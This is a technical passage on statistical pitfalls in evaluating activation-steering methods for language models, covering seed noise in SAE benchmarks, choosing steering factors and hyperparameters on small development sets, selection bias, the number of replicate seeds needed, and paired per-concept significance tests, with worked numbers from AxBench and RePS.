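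Using several judges doesn't have to mean making more judge calls. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compares three ways to spend a fixed number of calls when each judge has its own consistent leniency. With five judges and ten calls, all five judges could grade each of two texts. The differences in leniency would cancel, but the score would depend on only two texts. Assigning a random judge to each of ten texts covers more texts, but the lenient judges may come up more often than the strict ones. The third way is to rotate through the judges so that each grades two of the ten texts. *CyclicJudge* proves that rotation is never less precise than the other two, with the largest advantage when calls are few. Rotation does not remove any bias that all five judges share.

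### When the training seed picks the winner

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide the clearest evidence that training noise can determine the outcome of a comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAE quality. One experiment used four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, a design in which smaller dictionaries sit inside larger ones and each must work on its own. The variants differed only in how many dictionary sizes each training step used. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and scored all twelve SAEs on 34 metrics.

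For each metric, Chanin then checked which variant came first under each of the three seeds. The same variant came first all three times on only nine of the 34 metrics. On sixteen metrics, two different variants came first, and on the other nine, each seed produced a different winner. If someone had trained each variant once and used one of those last nine metrics, either of the other seeds would have given them a different winner.

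The same variant won all three times on nine of the 34 metrics, well above the two or so expected if winners were random. Another nine metrics had three different winners, which, as Chanin points out, is no more than chance would produce. The 34 metrics are not independent, since many are versions of the same test with a different setting.

Chanin also split each metric's variance into three parts: differences between variants, differences between training seeds, and fluctuation between checkpoints within one training run. Variants accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven metrics, a level that pure noise would almost never reach in this design. For one test, which measures how well a single SAE direction can classify text, variants accounted for 5% of the variance, seeds for 71% and checkpoints for 24%.

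To measure evaluation noise separately, Chanin ran each test five times on one fixed SAE. Scores on the single-direction test averaged 0.722, with a standard deviation of 0.009. From this, Chanin calculated that two single-run scores must differ by at least 0.035 before evaluation noise becomes an unlikely explanation. That threshold does not include training noise, so showing that one SAE design is better than another requires a larger gap.

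Three seeds are the minimum for such an analysis, and Chanin warns that the individual percentages are imprecise. The variants were also deliberately similar. In another experiment, with four SAEs that differed more from one another, the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 instead of 0.08, although Chanin trained each of those SAEs only once.

None of the 34 metrics is a steering score, and most AxBench methods are less exposed to this problem because they train a separate vector for each concept. SAE steering is the exception because it takes the directions for all the concepts at a site from one trained SAE, so random variation in that SAE's training is part of V_shared. Retraining the SAE might not produce comparable directions. Chanin cites earlier work in which only about 30% of features recurred when researchers retrained an SAE with another seed. AxBench's score for SAE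 steering therefore applies only to the particular SAEs it used, and we cannot tell from its 500 concepts how well SAEs from another training run would have done.

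## Choosing steering strength and settings on a small development set

Experimenters also use judge scores to set up each steering method before its final test. In AxBench, the scores determine the steering factor for each concept. Experimenters can also use them to choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, once for all 500 concepts. Both choices are based on few outputs. A poor learning rate can lower the score of every concept, not just one as a poor factor does.

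### Fourteen factors and five instructions

AxBench picks the best of 14 steering factors on five instructions and scores it on five others. Wu and colleagues state that they chose the factor "independently for every concept", although Jørgensen and Hansen say the benchmark uses one factor for all concepts.

Five outputs per factor are a noisy basis for this choice. All 14 factors are tested on the same five instructions, so differences in instruction difficulty largely cancel out, but the noise from sampling and judging remains. With the invented variances from the previous section (0.09 for sampled text and 0.03 for judging), the standard deviation is √(0.12/5) ≈ 0.15 for a factor's average and about 0.22 for the difference between two averages. The worse of two factors will therefore get the higher average about 1% of the time if the true gap is 0.5 points, and about a third of the time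 if it is 0.1.

Mistakes are therefore most likely when they cost least, but they still cost something. Suppose three factors work for a concept, with true scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, and the other eleven are too poor to win. With the same noise, the search has these results on average:

- The winning factor scores 0.97 on the five instructions used to choose it.
- The same factor scores 0.85 on new instructions.
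- The best factor would score 0.90, but the search finds it only 53% of the time.

Luck inflates the 0.97. AxBench scores the chosen factor on held-out instructions, which removes this inflation, so the benchmark would report 0.85. Held-out scoring cannot recover the missing 0.05, because it doesn't change which factor was chosen.

Jørgensen and Hansen used more outputs for each choice. They tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, chose the best strength using 15 of the instructions, and scored it on the other five. They rotated the groups so that every instruction was used for testing, and repeated this with ten random splits. Choosing on 15 instructions instead of five cuts the noise in each average from 0.15 to 0.09. Repeating the splits keeps the result from depending on a single random split, but every repeat reuses the same 400 outputs.

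*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a stress test for steering methods, chooses one strength per method on separate calibration data and uses it in every later test. It warns that some methods respond irregularly as the strength changes, which can produce unreliable, isolated peaks in the scores. With only five instructions, an isolated peak may also be pure noise. A factor is a safer choice when nearby factors also score well than when it scores slightly higher but nearby factors do not.

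### Selected and best-possible factors

In the example, selection noise lowers the score by 0.05 points, from 0.90 at the best factor to 0.85 at the selected one. The main results tables for AxBench and RePS give scores only at selected factors, so they do not show how large this loss is for each method.

Bao and colleagues call factor selection brittle. They train the factor together with the steering vector, so they do not have to search for a factor for each concept. The table gives a partial comparison, using their steering scores for vectors with selected and learned factors. "Standard" training makes the concept's example responses more likely, without using a contrasting response.

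| Model and layer | Training | Selected factor | Learned factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Standard | 0.663 | 0.736 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | RePS | 0.756 | 0.769 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Standard | 0.788 | 0.821 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | RePS | 0.892 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 | Standard | 0.798 | 0.919 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 | RePS | 0.947 | 0.982 |

The learned factor did better in five of the six comparisons. But learning the factor changes the training, so the vectors differ too. The hyperparameter searches also differed. On Gemma, the grid for learned factors has 192 combinations, while the selected-factor scores come from the RePS paper, which used 72 runs. The gaps therefore do not measure the loss from selecting a factor, and a learned factor is not necessarily the best possible one.

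*Amplitude-Only FFN Intervention for Tool-Structured LLM Inference* (2026) reports both quantities for another kind of intervention, which rescales activity in a model's feed-forward layers to improve its use of software tools. It compares practical ways of choosing among versions of the intervention with an oracle that picks the best version after seeing the scores. As the paper points out, this means nobody could deploy the oracle. On Qwen3.5, the practical selector gained 4.27 percentage points and the oracle gained 11.99. On the full tests of two older Qwen models, the oracle gained 6.87 and 2.92 points, but a fixed version chosen on training data lost 0.11 and 0.22.

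An oracle score can also overstate the possible gain from better selection. If all 14 factors were equally good for a concept, the highest of their held-out averages would be about 1.7 standard deviations above the true score. With a standard deviation of 0.15, that would look like a gain of 0.26. Choosing the factor on a large set of instructions and scoring it on new ones would give a fair estimate of how well the best factor performs.

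### Prompting has no factor to choose

Prompting and AxBench's fine-tuning methods have no steering factor, so Wu and colleagues scored one reply to each held-out instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise report a plain average for prompting over their 20 instructions.

A noisy choice of factor therefore can't lower prompting's score, but prompting also doesn't benefit from a search. If GPT-4o mini writes a weak prompt for a concept, that prompt is still used in the test, whereas a steering vector that works badly at one strength can be tried at 13 others.

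A fairer comparison would have GPT-4o mini write 14 prompts per concept and choose among them with the same five instructions. This should raise prompting's score, so prompting would keep its lead in AxBench. A better factor search could matter where that lead is small, as at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, where prompting scored 0.698 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.633. That gap of 0.065 is close to the selection loss of 0.05 in the example.

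Papers also differ in which methods get a factor search. In the RePS experiments, LoRA and LoReFT also have a steering factor, searched over 14 values from 0.2 to 5.

### How AxBench chose its other settings

Wu and colleagues tuned each trained method in AxBench on ten concepts, which overlap the 500 test concepts. This can barely affect a 500-concept average, which would rise by only 0.006 even if tuning inflated all ten scores by 0.3 points. The overlap could matter more for SFT, whose average covers only 20 concepts.

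*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) steers models to obey system instructions over conflicting user requests. It chose its steering settings on 30 synthetic examples separate from both of its test benchmarks. In one example, the system instruction requires at least ten words and the user asks for at most three, so a program can check the response by counting words. Checking by program removes judge noise, but settings chosen on such simple conflicts may not be the best for the benchmarks.

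A bigger concern with AxBench is that Wu and colleagues chose the settings of some methods without checking how well they steered. To save compute, they tuned methods that can also detect concepts based only on how well they detected them. This affected ReFT-r1, the linear probe (a classifier whose weights serve as the steering vector) and the supervised steering vector, which uses standard training.

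AxBench's results suggest that detection scores are a poor guide to steering performance. The probe and ReFT-r1 had nearly the same average detection score (0.940 and 0.938 out of 1), but the probe scored 0.098 for steering and ReFT-r1 scored 0.543. When Wu and colleagues used detection scores to choose SAE directions, the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

AxBench's supervised steering vector scored 0.072 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, while a vector with standard training scored 0.663 at the same site in the RePS paper. The RePS paper tuned its vector on steering scores and also varied the steering factor at random during training, so we can't attribute the difference to tuning alone. The difference is larger than the gap between most pairs of methods in AxBench's table, which suggests that a method's rank can depend heavily on how it was trained and tuned.

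The size of the search also differed between methods. On the smaller Gemma, AxBench's grid has 192 combinations of settings for ReFT-r1, 48 for the supervised steering vector and 40 for LoRA.

### The three concepts used to tune RePS

The RePS paper compares three training objectives: RePS, standard training and BiPO, an earlier objective that also learns from pairs of responses. It trains a steering vector, a LoRA and a LoReFT with each objective. To keep the comparison fair, Wu and colleagues gave every combination of method and objective the same number of tuning runs on a given model. For the Gemma-2 models, this was 72 runs. At each of three layers, they tried 24 combinations of batch size, learning rate, training length and dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training. For the larger Gemma-3 models, it was 168 runs, with 24 combinations at each of seven layers.

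They put the total at about 1,000 runs and say that this ruled out a full-sized development set. Training one concept with RePS takes five to eight minutes, so 72 runs on 500 concepts would take 3,000 to 4,800 hours for a single method and objective. With three concepts, the same runs would take 18 to 29 hours.

To pick the three concepts, Wu and colleagues drew ten at random from AxBench's list for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They used RePS to train a steering vector for each and scored it at a range of steering factors. They then kept the three concepts whose scores across these factors correlated best with the average. These were online gambling, "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects", and specific names and places, particularly in legal contexts.

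This procedure favours concepts that respond to the steering factor in a typical way, but those concepts may be easier or harder to steer than average. A concept that always scored half a point below the average could still correlate perfectly with that average. All three chosen concepts appear to be ordinary text concepts, while a third of the list they came from concerns code or mathematics. The paper reports that steering scores differ significantly between these categories.

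The search also omitted two of the four sites in the final test, so their settings came from other layers. On Gemma-2-2B, the search covered layers 7, 9 and 10, but the test used layers 10 and 20. On Gemma-2-9B, the search covered layers 16, 20 and 24, but the test used layers 20 and 31.

### Whether the selection favours RePS

Settings tuned on three concepts will work best on the other concepts if the three respond to training and steering in a typical way. Wu and colleagues checked this only for RePS. If gambling is a typical concept under RePS but an unusual one under standard training, the search may choose settings for standard training that work poorly on most other concepts. Standard training would then score lower on the final test than it could with better settings, even if the scoring were accurate.

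The effect is probably small. Wu and colleagues did not pick the concepts on which RePS scored highest or had the largest lead. They also found that RePS and standard training produce vectors that point in similar directions for the same concept, so a concept that is typical under one is probably typical under the other. RePS also beat standard training in 11 of the 12 comparisons on Gemma-2. For steering vectors, its lead ranged from 0.04 to 0.10.

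A lead of that size could still depend partly on tuning. Bao and colleagues found that RePS leads standard training by 0.093 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B with selected factors, but by only 0.033 with learned ones. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the lead falls from 0.104 to 0.065. This comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning, because their learned-factor version trains only the half of RePS that promotes the concept. They also tuned that version on the same three concepts, so any bias from the choice of concepts would also affect their results.

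RePS also benefited from development work outside the 72 runs. Wu and colleagues used a small development set to try several versions of it, including one with extra training pairs and one without the half that suppresses the concept. But they also applied one improvement, varying the factor during training, to standard training. For Gemma-3, they used the output length at which prompting scored best on the three concepts, which favoured prompting.

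Some methods may be tuned better than others even when all get the same number of runs. On Gemma-2, the grid included only two learning rates, 0.04 and 0.08, for every method. On the 9B model, the search selected the lower rate for LoReFT under all three objectives, which suggests that an even lower one might have been better. AxBench used rates of at most 0.001 in its LoReFT search. With standard training, LoReFT scored 0.777 and 0.764 at the two 9B sites in AxBench, compared with 0.722 and 0.725 in the RePS paper. The two setups differ in other ways, but a grid suited to steering vectors may have lowered LoReFT's scores. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA and LoReFT might perform better with a more exhaustive search.

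One could test for bias directly by repeating the search with two sets of three concepts, one chosen by their scores under standard training and the other at random. If RePS kept about the same lead with both sets, the original choice of concepts would not explain that lead.

### The best of 72 settings

If all 72 settings were equally good and their development scores differed only by independent noise, the highest score would be, on average, about 2.4 standard deviations above the true value. The invented variances imply a standard deviation of about 0.1 points for an average over three concepts. A method with a true score of 0.80 would therefore score about 1.04 at its highest-scoring setting.

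The inflation is proportional to the noise. In the RePS paper, the highest scores from three replicate runs differed by at most 0.05, which suggests the noise may be lower. With noise of 0.03, the inflation would be 0.07. The number of settings matters less. The best score is about 1.9 standard deviations too high with 24 settings and about 2.7 with 168.

In practice, some settings really are better than others. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true scores and σ the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose that both are normally distributed. A perfect choice would beat the average setting by some amount. Choosing the highest development score captures, on average, this fraction of that gain:

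τ / √(τ² + σ²)

If τ is 0.05 and σ is 0.1, the fraction is 45%. The chosen setting appears to be 0.27 points better than average but is actually 0.05 points better. The best of the 72 settings would be 0.12 points better. If some settings fail badly, so τ is 0.2, the fraction rises to 89%.

For a claim about 500 concepts, σ also includes variation in which settings work best for each concept. A learning rate that works for a concept about gambling may be too high for one about code. Only using more concepts would reduce this part of the error.

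### Broken settings and near-ties

A small development set works well for identifying settings that fail. When Bao and colleagues tuned standard training on Qwen2.5-32B, a range of very large training factors scored about 0.41, while the range they finally used scored 0.80 in the full test. With noise of 0.1 in each score, a gap of 0.39 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Testing on a few concepts can also reveal a workable range of steering factors.

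Bao and colleagues compared different choices of which prompt tokens to steer, using ten concepts, and reported the highest score in the search grid for each choice. On Gemma-2-2B, steering the first two and last two tokens scored 0.70, while steering the first four and last four scored 0.69, as did steering only the last four. Steering only the first eight scored 0.58. These results are reasonable grounds for rejecting the first eight tokens, but the top three scores are too close to rank.

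Using the first two and last two tokens also scored highest on the other two models, by 0.01 and 0.03 points. Leading on all three models is better evidence than any one of these narrow leads, so this choice is a sensible default, but another could still score slightly better over 500 concepts.

### Better use of a small tuning budget

One remedy is to try fewer settings on more concepts. A search over 72 settings with three concepts trains 216 vectors. The table shows other ways to divide those 216 trainings, again with τ = 0.05 and noise of 0.1 for a three-concept average. Gains are relative to the average setting.

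| Settings | Concepts | Noise in each score | Apparent gain of the winner | Real gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 3 | 0.100 | 0.27 | 0.053 |
| 24 | 9 | 0.058 | 0.15 | 0.064 |
| 12 | 18 | 0.041 | 0.11 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.029 | 0.07 | 0.055 |

The real gain changes little, so the original design is less wasteful than it looks. But with 12 settings and 18 concepts, the apparent gain is much closer to the real gain, and the development set has room for code and mathematics concepts. The experimenter should drop near-duplicate settings but keep the range wide enough that the best value is unlikely to lie outside it.

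Successive elimination avoids fixing the number of settings in advance. For example, an experimenter could try all 72 settings on one concept, the best 18 on four more, and the best six on another twelve. This also takes 216 trainings but tests each of the six finalists on 17 concepts. Successive elimination works well when many settings are broken. When most are similar, the first round would discard good settings almost at random, because the noise from a single concept is about 0.17. In that case, the first round should use more concepts or remove only obvious failures.

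Rerunning the finalists checks whether their high scores were due to chance. The experimenter retrains the top five settings with new seeds on, for example, 20 new concepts, and chooses among them using only the new scores. This takes 100 more trainings and reduces the noise to about 0.04. If the five are equally good, the best score will still be about 0.05 points too high, so the reported score must come from a separate test. If the finalists remain tied, the one that needs the least compute is a reasonable choice. Running two of the tied settings through the full benchmark is also useful, because a lead over another method is unreliable if it disappears with an equally good setting.

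The development set can also leave out whole categories to test whether the settings carry over to them. To tune their method for labelling SAE directions, Jørgensen and Hansen used one layer and seven online forums, and held out another layer and four other forums.

Bao and colleagues learn the steering factor, which removes the need to choose one for each concept but makes the shared settings more important. They found that vectors trained this way are highly sensitive to hyperparameters, and a poor choice of these affects every concept. They estimate that the extra tuning takes up to 768 runs and that this is offset after about 55 vectors, since each vector no longer needs a search over 14 factors (768/14 ≈ 55). This assumes that a training run takes no longer than testing one factor on a finished vector. Training usually takes longer, so the number of vectors needed is probably higher.

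## What one seed or three replicate runs can show

After choosing the settings, an experimenter can run the final test once or repeat it with other seeds. Wu and colleagues used a single seed for every experiment in the RePS paper. They cite limited compute and the variability that generation and judging already add. Their scores had also appeared stable in a small set of replicate runs.

### The replicate runs

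For each of two settings, Wu and colleagues ran the same configuration three times with different seeds. The three runs produced similar distributions of steering scores, and their highest scores differed by at most 0.05.

Neither the figure's caption nor the text identifies the two settings or the concepts. The stated reason for the check was the small size of the development set, so the runs probably used the three concepts in that set. Each distribution probably contains the scores at different steering factors, in which case its highest score would be the one at the best factor.

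The replicate runs repeated training, generation and judging. RePS training also draws steering factors at random from a fixed list (for vectors on Gemma-2, ten values from 2 to 20). The hyperparameters stayed the same, and presumably the training examples did too, so the runs do not show how much changing either would affect the score.

The highest score across several factors can vary less between runs than the individual scores do. If 14 factors were equally good and their scores varied independently, the standard deviation of the highest score would be a little over half that of a single score. Two runs could also have the same highest score at different factors.

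The same appendix reports that scores varied much less across tuning runs when training sampled the steering factor at random. Those runs had different hyperparameters, so this result shows that training became less sensitive to its settings but doesn't measure how closely repeated runs agree.

### What three runs reveal about the spread

Three scores with a range of 0.05 have a standard deviation s between 0.025 and 0.029. It is lowest (0.05/2) when the middle score is halfway between the other two, and highest (0.05/√3) when two of the scores are equal.

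The quantity of interest is σ, the standard deviation over an unlimited number of runs. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, then for n runs

(n − 1)s²/σ²

follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, the probability that this quantity is below x is 1 − e^(−x/2). It is below 0.051 in 2.5% of cases and above 7.38 in another 2.5%. Solving for σ at these two values gives a 95% interval from 0.52s to 6.3s. The replicate runs for one setting are therefore compatible with a σ as low as 0.013 or as high as 0.16 to 0.18.

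Pooling the two settings gives four degrees of freedom and lowers the upper limit on σ to 2.9s, or 0.07 to 0.08. This assumes that σ is the same for both settings and that both had a range of 0.05. The reported figure is a maximum, so one setting may have had a smaller range.

The check still suggests that σ for the highest development score is below 0.1. If σ were 0.1, three runs would fall within 0.05 of one another only about 7% of the time, and two sets of three would both do so about 0.5% of the time.

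The interval also assumes that scores are normally distributed, which is a poor description of training that occasionally fails. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained three Greek reasoning models, and one scored far below the other two. They interpret this as an occasional failure, not symmetric noise. If they had trained only the other two, the scores would have differed by 0.2 points. Three runs will all succeed 73% of the time if the procedure fails one time in ten, and 30% of the time if it fails one time in three.

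The three Greek models also show that one measure can be stable while another is not. Their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Similar maximum steering scores are therefore weak evidence that other measures, such as the concept ratings at a fixed factor, are stable.

### The published gaps

Wu and colleagues conclude that RePS consistently beats standard training. The table gives their scores for steering vectors, along with one LoReFT result. Each Gemma-2 score is an average over 500 concepts, and each Gemma-3 score is an average over 100 concepts.

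| Method | Model and layer | RePS | Standard | RePS lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.756 | 0.663 | +0.093 |
| Steering vector | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.606 | 0.568 | +0.038 |
| Steering vector | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.892 | 0.788 | +0.104 |
| Steering vector | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.624 | 0.580 | +0.044 |
| Steering vector | Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.230 | 1.219 | +0.011 |
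| Steering vector | Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.269 | 1.228 | +0.041 |
| LoReFT | Gemma-2-2B, layer-10 concepts | 0.758 | 0.768 | −0.010 |

For LoRA, the lead was 0.053 to 0.088 on Gemma-2 but only 0.007 and 0.008 on the two Gemma-3 models.

Four of the six leads for steering vectors are smaller than the 0.05 range in the replicate runs, but that is not enough reason to dismiss them. The 0.05 describes a maximum on probably three concepts, while the leads are differences between averages over hundreds. Similarly, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that one training recipe was 6.9 points better than another, which is less than the 7.7-point range across their three seeds. But the 6.9 points came from 15 separately trained models, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

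If the noise is independent between concepts, going from three concepts to 500 divides the standard deviation by roughly √(500/3) ≈ 13, and going from three to 100 divides it by about 5.8. The difference between two objectives' scores has √2 times the standard deviation of either score.

| σ on three concepts | Noise in the gap, 500 concepts | Noise in the gap, 100 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.029 (estimate from the replicate runs) | 0.003 | 0.007 |
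| 0.083 (upper limit, two settings pooled) | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| 0.181 (upper limit, one setting) | 0.020 | 0.044 |

Even in the last row, the lead of 0.093 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B is nearly five times the noise. The lead of 0.038 at layer 20 is about twice the noise in that row and about four times the noise in the middle row. The lead of 0.011 on Gemma-3-12B is only 1.5 times the noise even in the most favourable row, so it does not show which objective is better there. LoReFT's gap of 0.010 in the other direction is also inconclusive unless the noise is close to the lowest estimate.

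The conversion is only a rough guide, because the final test averages scores on held-out instructions at a selected factor, and that average may vary more or less than a maximum does. The assumption that concepts vary independently matters more. If all of the 0.029 came from something that shifts every concept's score together, testing more concepts would not reduce it. The gap between objectives would then have a standard deviation of 0.041, which is larger than the lead of 0.038. Replicate runs that report only an average over three concepts cannot show whether the variation is independent or shared.

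A rerun of the full benchmark is more direct evidence. Wizwand's *Concept Steering on AXBENCH D_L20^G9B*, an online table of published results, lists two scores for the RePS vector at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B: 0.892, which Wu and colleagues published, and 0.877, apparently from a later rerun by another group. The two scores for prompting are 1.075 and 1.079.

With the lower score, RePS would still lead standard training by 0.089. But the 0.015 change is about five times the expected difference between two runs of one method in the first row of the conversion table. One pair of scores isn't enough to tell whether the noise is larger than assumed in that row or the rerun differed in some other way, such as its code or the version of the judge.

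The RePS vector also led in all six comparisons. If the two objectives were equally good and the comparisons were independent, one of them would win all six only one time in 32. But each Gemma-2 model used the same hyperparameters at both layers. If the hyperparameters decided the winner, there would be only four independent comparisons, and one objective would win all four one time in eight.

### Whether noise elsewhere justifies one seed

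Noisy results usually call for more repetition, so it can seem backwards to cite variation in generation and judging as a reason not to repeat training runs. Large generation noise can hide training noise but does not remove it, because the variances add.

One run of the benchmark trains 500 vectors and scores 2,500 sampled replies, so its result already averages over many repeats of each random step. With the invented variances used earlier, training, sampling and judging together give one concept's score a variance of 0.044. The average over 500 concepts then has a standard deviation of √(0.044/500) ≈ 0.009, and the gap between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.013. A second seed would reduce the gap's standard deviation to 0.009. A lead of 0.093 would then be ten standard deviations instead of seven, which would not change the conclusion.

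The reasoning fails when an error affects all the concepts. On Gemma-2-2B, the three-concept search chose batches of 6 examples and 18 passes through the data for the RePS vector, but batches of 12 and only 6 passes for standard training. With 72 training examples, that is 216 updates for RePS and 36 for standard training. The shorter training may suit the standard objective, but if the search chose it by chance, all 500 standard vectors were undertrained, and rerunning the final test with new seeds would reproduce the unfair gap. Detecting this would require repeating the hyperparameter search with other seeds or concepts.

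One seed is also not enough when there are few concepts. Wu and colleagues tested whether steering vectors could suppress 20 rule-based behaviours, such as writing only in capital letters, when the user told the model to ignore its instructions. RePS beat standard training in five of six comparisons, with leads of 0.034 to 0.142, and trailed by 0.024 in the sixth. They took this as a hint that RePS generalizes better to different inputs. With only 20 concepts and the same invented variances, the gap between methods would have a standard deviation of about 0.07. Three of the five leads are close to that or smaller, and the largest is only about twice as big. The true noise may be lower because programs checked whether each reply followed the rule, but we can't tell how much lower from one seed.

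The third case is a small gap between scores. Bao and colleagues compared their learned steering factors with the published RePS score at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Their vector scored 0.886, which is 0.006 below the published 0.892, and they discuss this as an exception to the general advantage of learned factors. But the same vector is 0.009 above the 0.877 that Wizwand lists for RePS, so the exception may be due only to which run supplied the baseline.

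### Three seeds on ten concepts

AxBench averaged results over three seeds in one of its smaller experiments, which tested how the amount of training data affects scores on ten concepts. Its main results rely on hundreds of concepts.

Extra seeds are more useful in the smaller experiment. With the invented variances, the average from one run on ten concepts has a standard deviation of 0.066. Averaging three seeds reduces this to 0.038, still about four times the standard deviation of 0.009 for a single run on 500 concepts. Three seeds on ten concepts can reveal a large effect, such as a method's score dropping sharply when it has too few examples, but the results are too noisy to rank two methods that differ by 0.03.

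Reporting only the average also leaves out how much the scores varied between seeds. An average of 0.70 could come from scores of 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71, or from 0.50, 0.80 and 0.80. A paper can fit all three scores in one table cell.

Bao and colleagues ran a small experiment and a large one, so readers can check how well the small one predicts the large one. They compared vectors that edit every token with vectors that edit only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. Both kinds had learned factors and, apparently, standard training. The small experiment averaged three seeds on ten concepts, and the large one used 500 concepts for the Gemma models and 100 for Qwen.

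| Model | Lead of four-token editing, small test | Lead, large test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.05 | 0.022 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.06 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23 | 0.130 |

The small test predicted the winner on all three models, but it overstated every lead by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.3. Selection probably explains part of this, because the small-test scores are the highest in a search grid and this choice of four tokens was the best of several. The ten concepts may also have suited four-token editing better than most concepts would. Averaging over seeds doesn't correct either problem, because every seed uses the same ten concepts and the selection comes after the averaging.

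### What three seeds add

A single run on many concepts can show that one method beats another on those concepts if the lead is large and the noise is mostly independent between concepts. The experimenter can estimate this independent noise from the spread of scores across concepts and use the estimate in a paired test. However, one run contains no information about noise that all the concepts share.

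With three seeds, an experimenter can roughly check for shared noise by comparing the benchmark averages. Averaging the three runs also divides the run-to-run noise by √3. If training fails one time in ten, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three runs will fail.

Three runs per method are still too few for strong conclusions from the runs alone. Even the clearest result, in which every run of one method beats every run of the other, would occur 10% of the time if the methods were equal, because 2 of the 20 equally likely ways to divide six ranked runs between them separate them completely. A significance test that assumes normal errors can give stronger evidence, but only if the gap between the averages exceeds about 2.3 times the standard deviation of one run. If that standard deviation is 0.029, the gap must be at least 0.066.

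### How many seeds a gap requires

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs that each method needs:

n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ]²

Δ is the true gap and σ is the standard deviation of one run's average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting the gap. Their σ was 4.4 points, so detecting a gap of 6.3 points would take about 11 seeds per method and detecting a gap of 3.2 points would take about 40, both more than they could run.

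For the steering vector at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the gap is 0.038. With σ = 0.0094 from the invented variances, the formula gives 2 × (3.24 × 0.0094/0.038)² ≈ 1.3, which rounds up to two seeds. The other gaps give very different seed counts.

| Comparison of RePS with standard training | Gap | σ of one run | Seeds per objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.093 | 0.0094 | 1 |
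| Steering vector, Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.038 | 0.0094 | 2 |
| LoReFT, Gemma-2-2B, layer-10 concepts | 0.010 | 0.0094 | 19 |
| Steering vector, Gemma-3-12B | 0.011 | 0.021 | 77 |

The table assumes that σ is known and that no noise is shared between concepts. A shared component with a standard deviation of 0.02 would raise σ in the second row to 0.022 and the number of seeds needed from two to eight. The published gap may also be larger than the true one, and the experiment would then need more seeds.

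The number of seeds required, n, depends on σ², which a three-run pilot estimates poorly. The 95% interval that Kirouane and Petrocheilos report for their σ runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. For the 6.3-point gap, the lower end implies 3 seeds per method and the upper end about 400. They discovered the size of their seed noise only after writing down five conclusions that it invalidated, so they recommend running replicates before comparing training recipes.

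Running more seeds to confirm the smallest gaps is rarely justified. At five to eight minutes per training, one more seed for both objectives at one site would take 1,000 trainings, or 83 to 133 hours. Nineteen seeds for LoReFT's gap of 0.010 would take 19,000 trainings, or at least 1,580 hours, and few users would notice a difference that small. It would be more sensible to report that result as a tie and use the extra runs for gaps of 0.03 to 0.05, where a few more seeds could change the conclusion.

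## Testing whether one method scores higher than another

The final test gives each method a score on every concept. Published tables usually show only the averages, but the scores on individual concepts can also be used to estimate how uncertain the difference between two averages is. The analysis subtracts one method's score from the other's on each concept, puts an interval around the average difference, and adjusts for the number of comparisons before ranking the methods.

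### One difference per concept

For each concept, let d be method A's score minus method B's, with each score averaged over that concept's held-out outputs. The estimated gap is the average of d over the C concepts, and its standard error is

SE = s/√C

where s is the standard deviation of the C differences. This average equals the gap between the two published averages, so pairing leaves the estimate alone and changes only its uncertainty.

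Pairing helps when the same concepts are hard for both methods. Suppose each method's concept scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.7. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.4² × 0.3) ≈ 0.31. Ignoring the pairing would give √(2 × 0.4²) ≈ 0.57 instead, and the same precision would require 3.3 times as many concepts.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) apply this analysis to AxBench in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, comparing a LoRA with a "shift adapter", which learns one vector per layer and adds it to the activations for every input. They trained both on Gemma-2-2B for all 500 concepts, with three seeds, and used AxBench's judge and prompts. The LoRA averaged 0.914 and the shift adapter 0.867. The paired difference (shift adapter minus LoRA) was −0.047, with a 95% interval from −0.072 to −0.021.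 The gap is small, but it is clearly larger than the noise between concepts, and it appeared with all three seeds (−0.05, −0.06 and −0.04).

### Outputs that share a concept

As with FLAS, outputs that share a concept are not independent evidence. Counting AxBench's 2,500 held-out outputs per site as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of outputs per concept and ρ is the correlation between the paired differences of two outputs on the same concept. With five outputs, the factor is 1.34 if ρ is 0.2 and 2.24 if ρ is 1.

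*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language-model evaluations, cites work in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the usual ones. A difference that large requires more than nine outputs per item. AxBench has only five, but an analysis that pooled several replicate runs could have enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another recent study, which found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Correct confidence intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as those reported.

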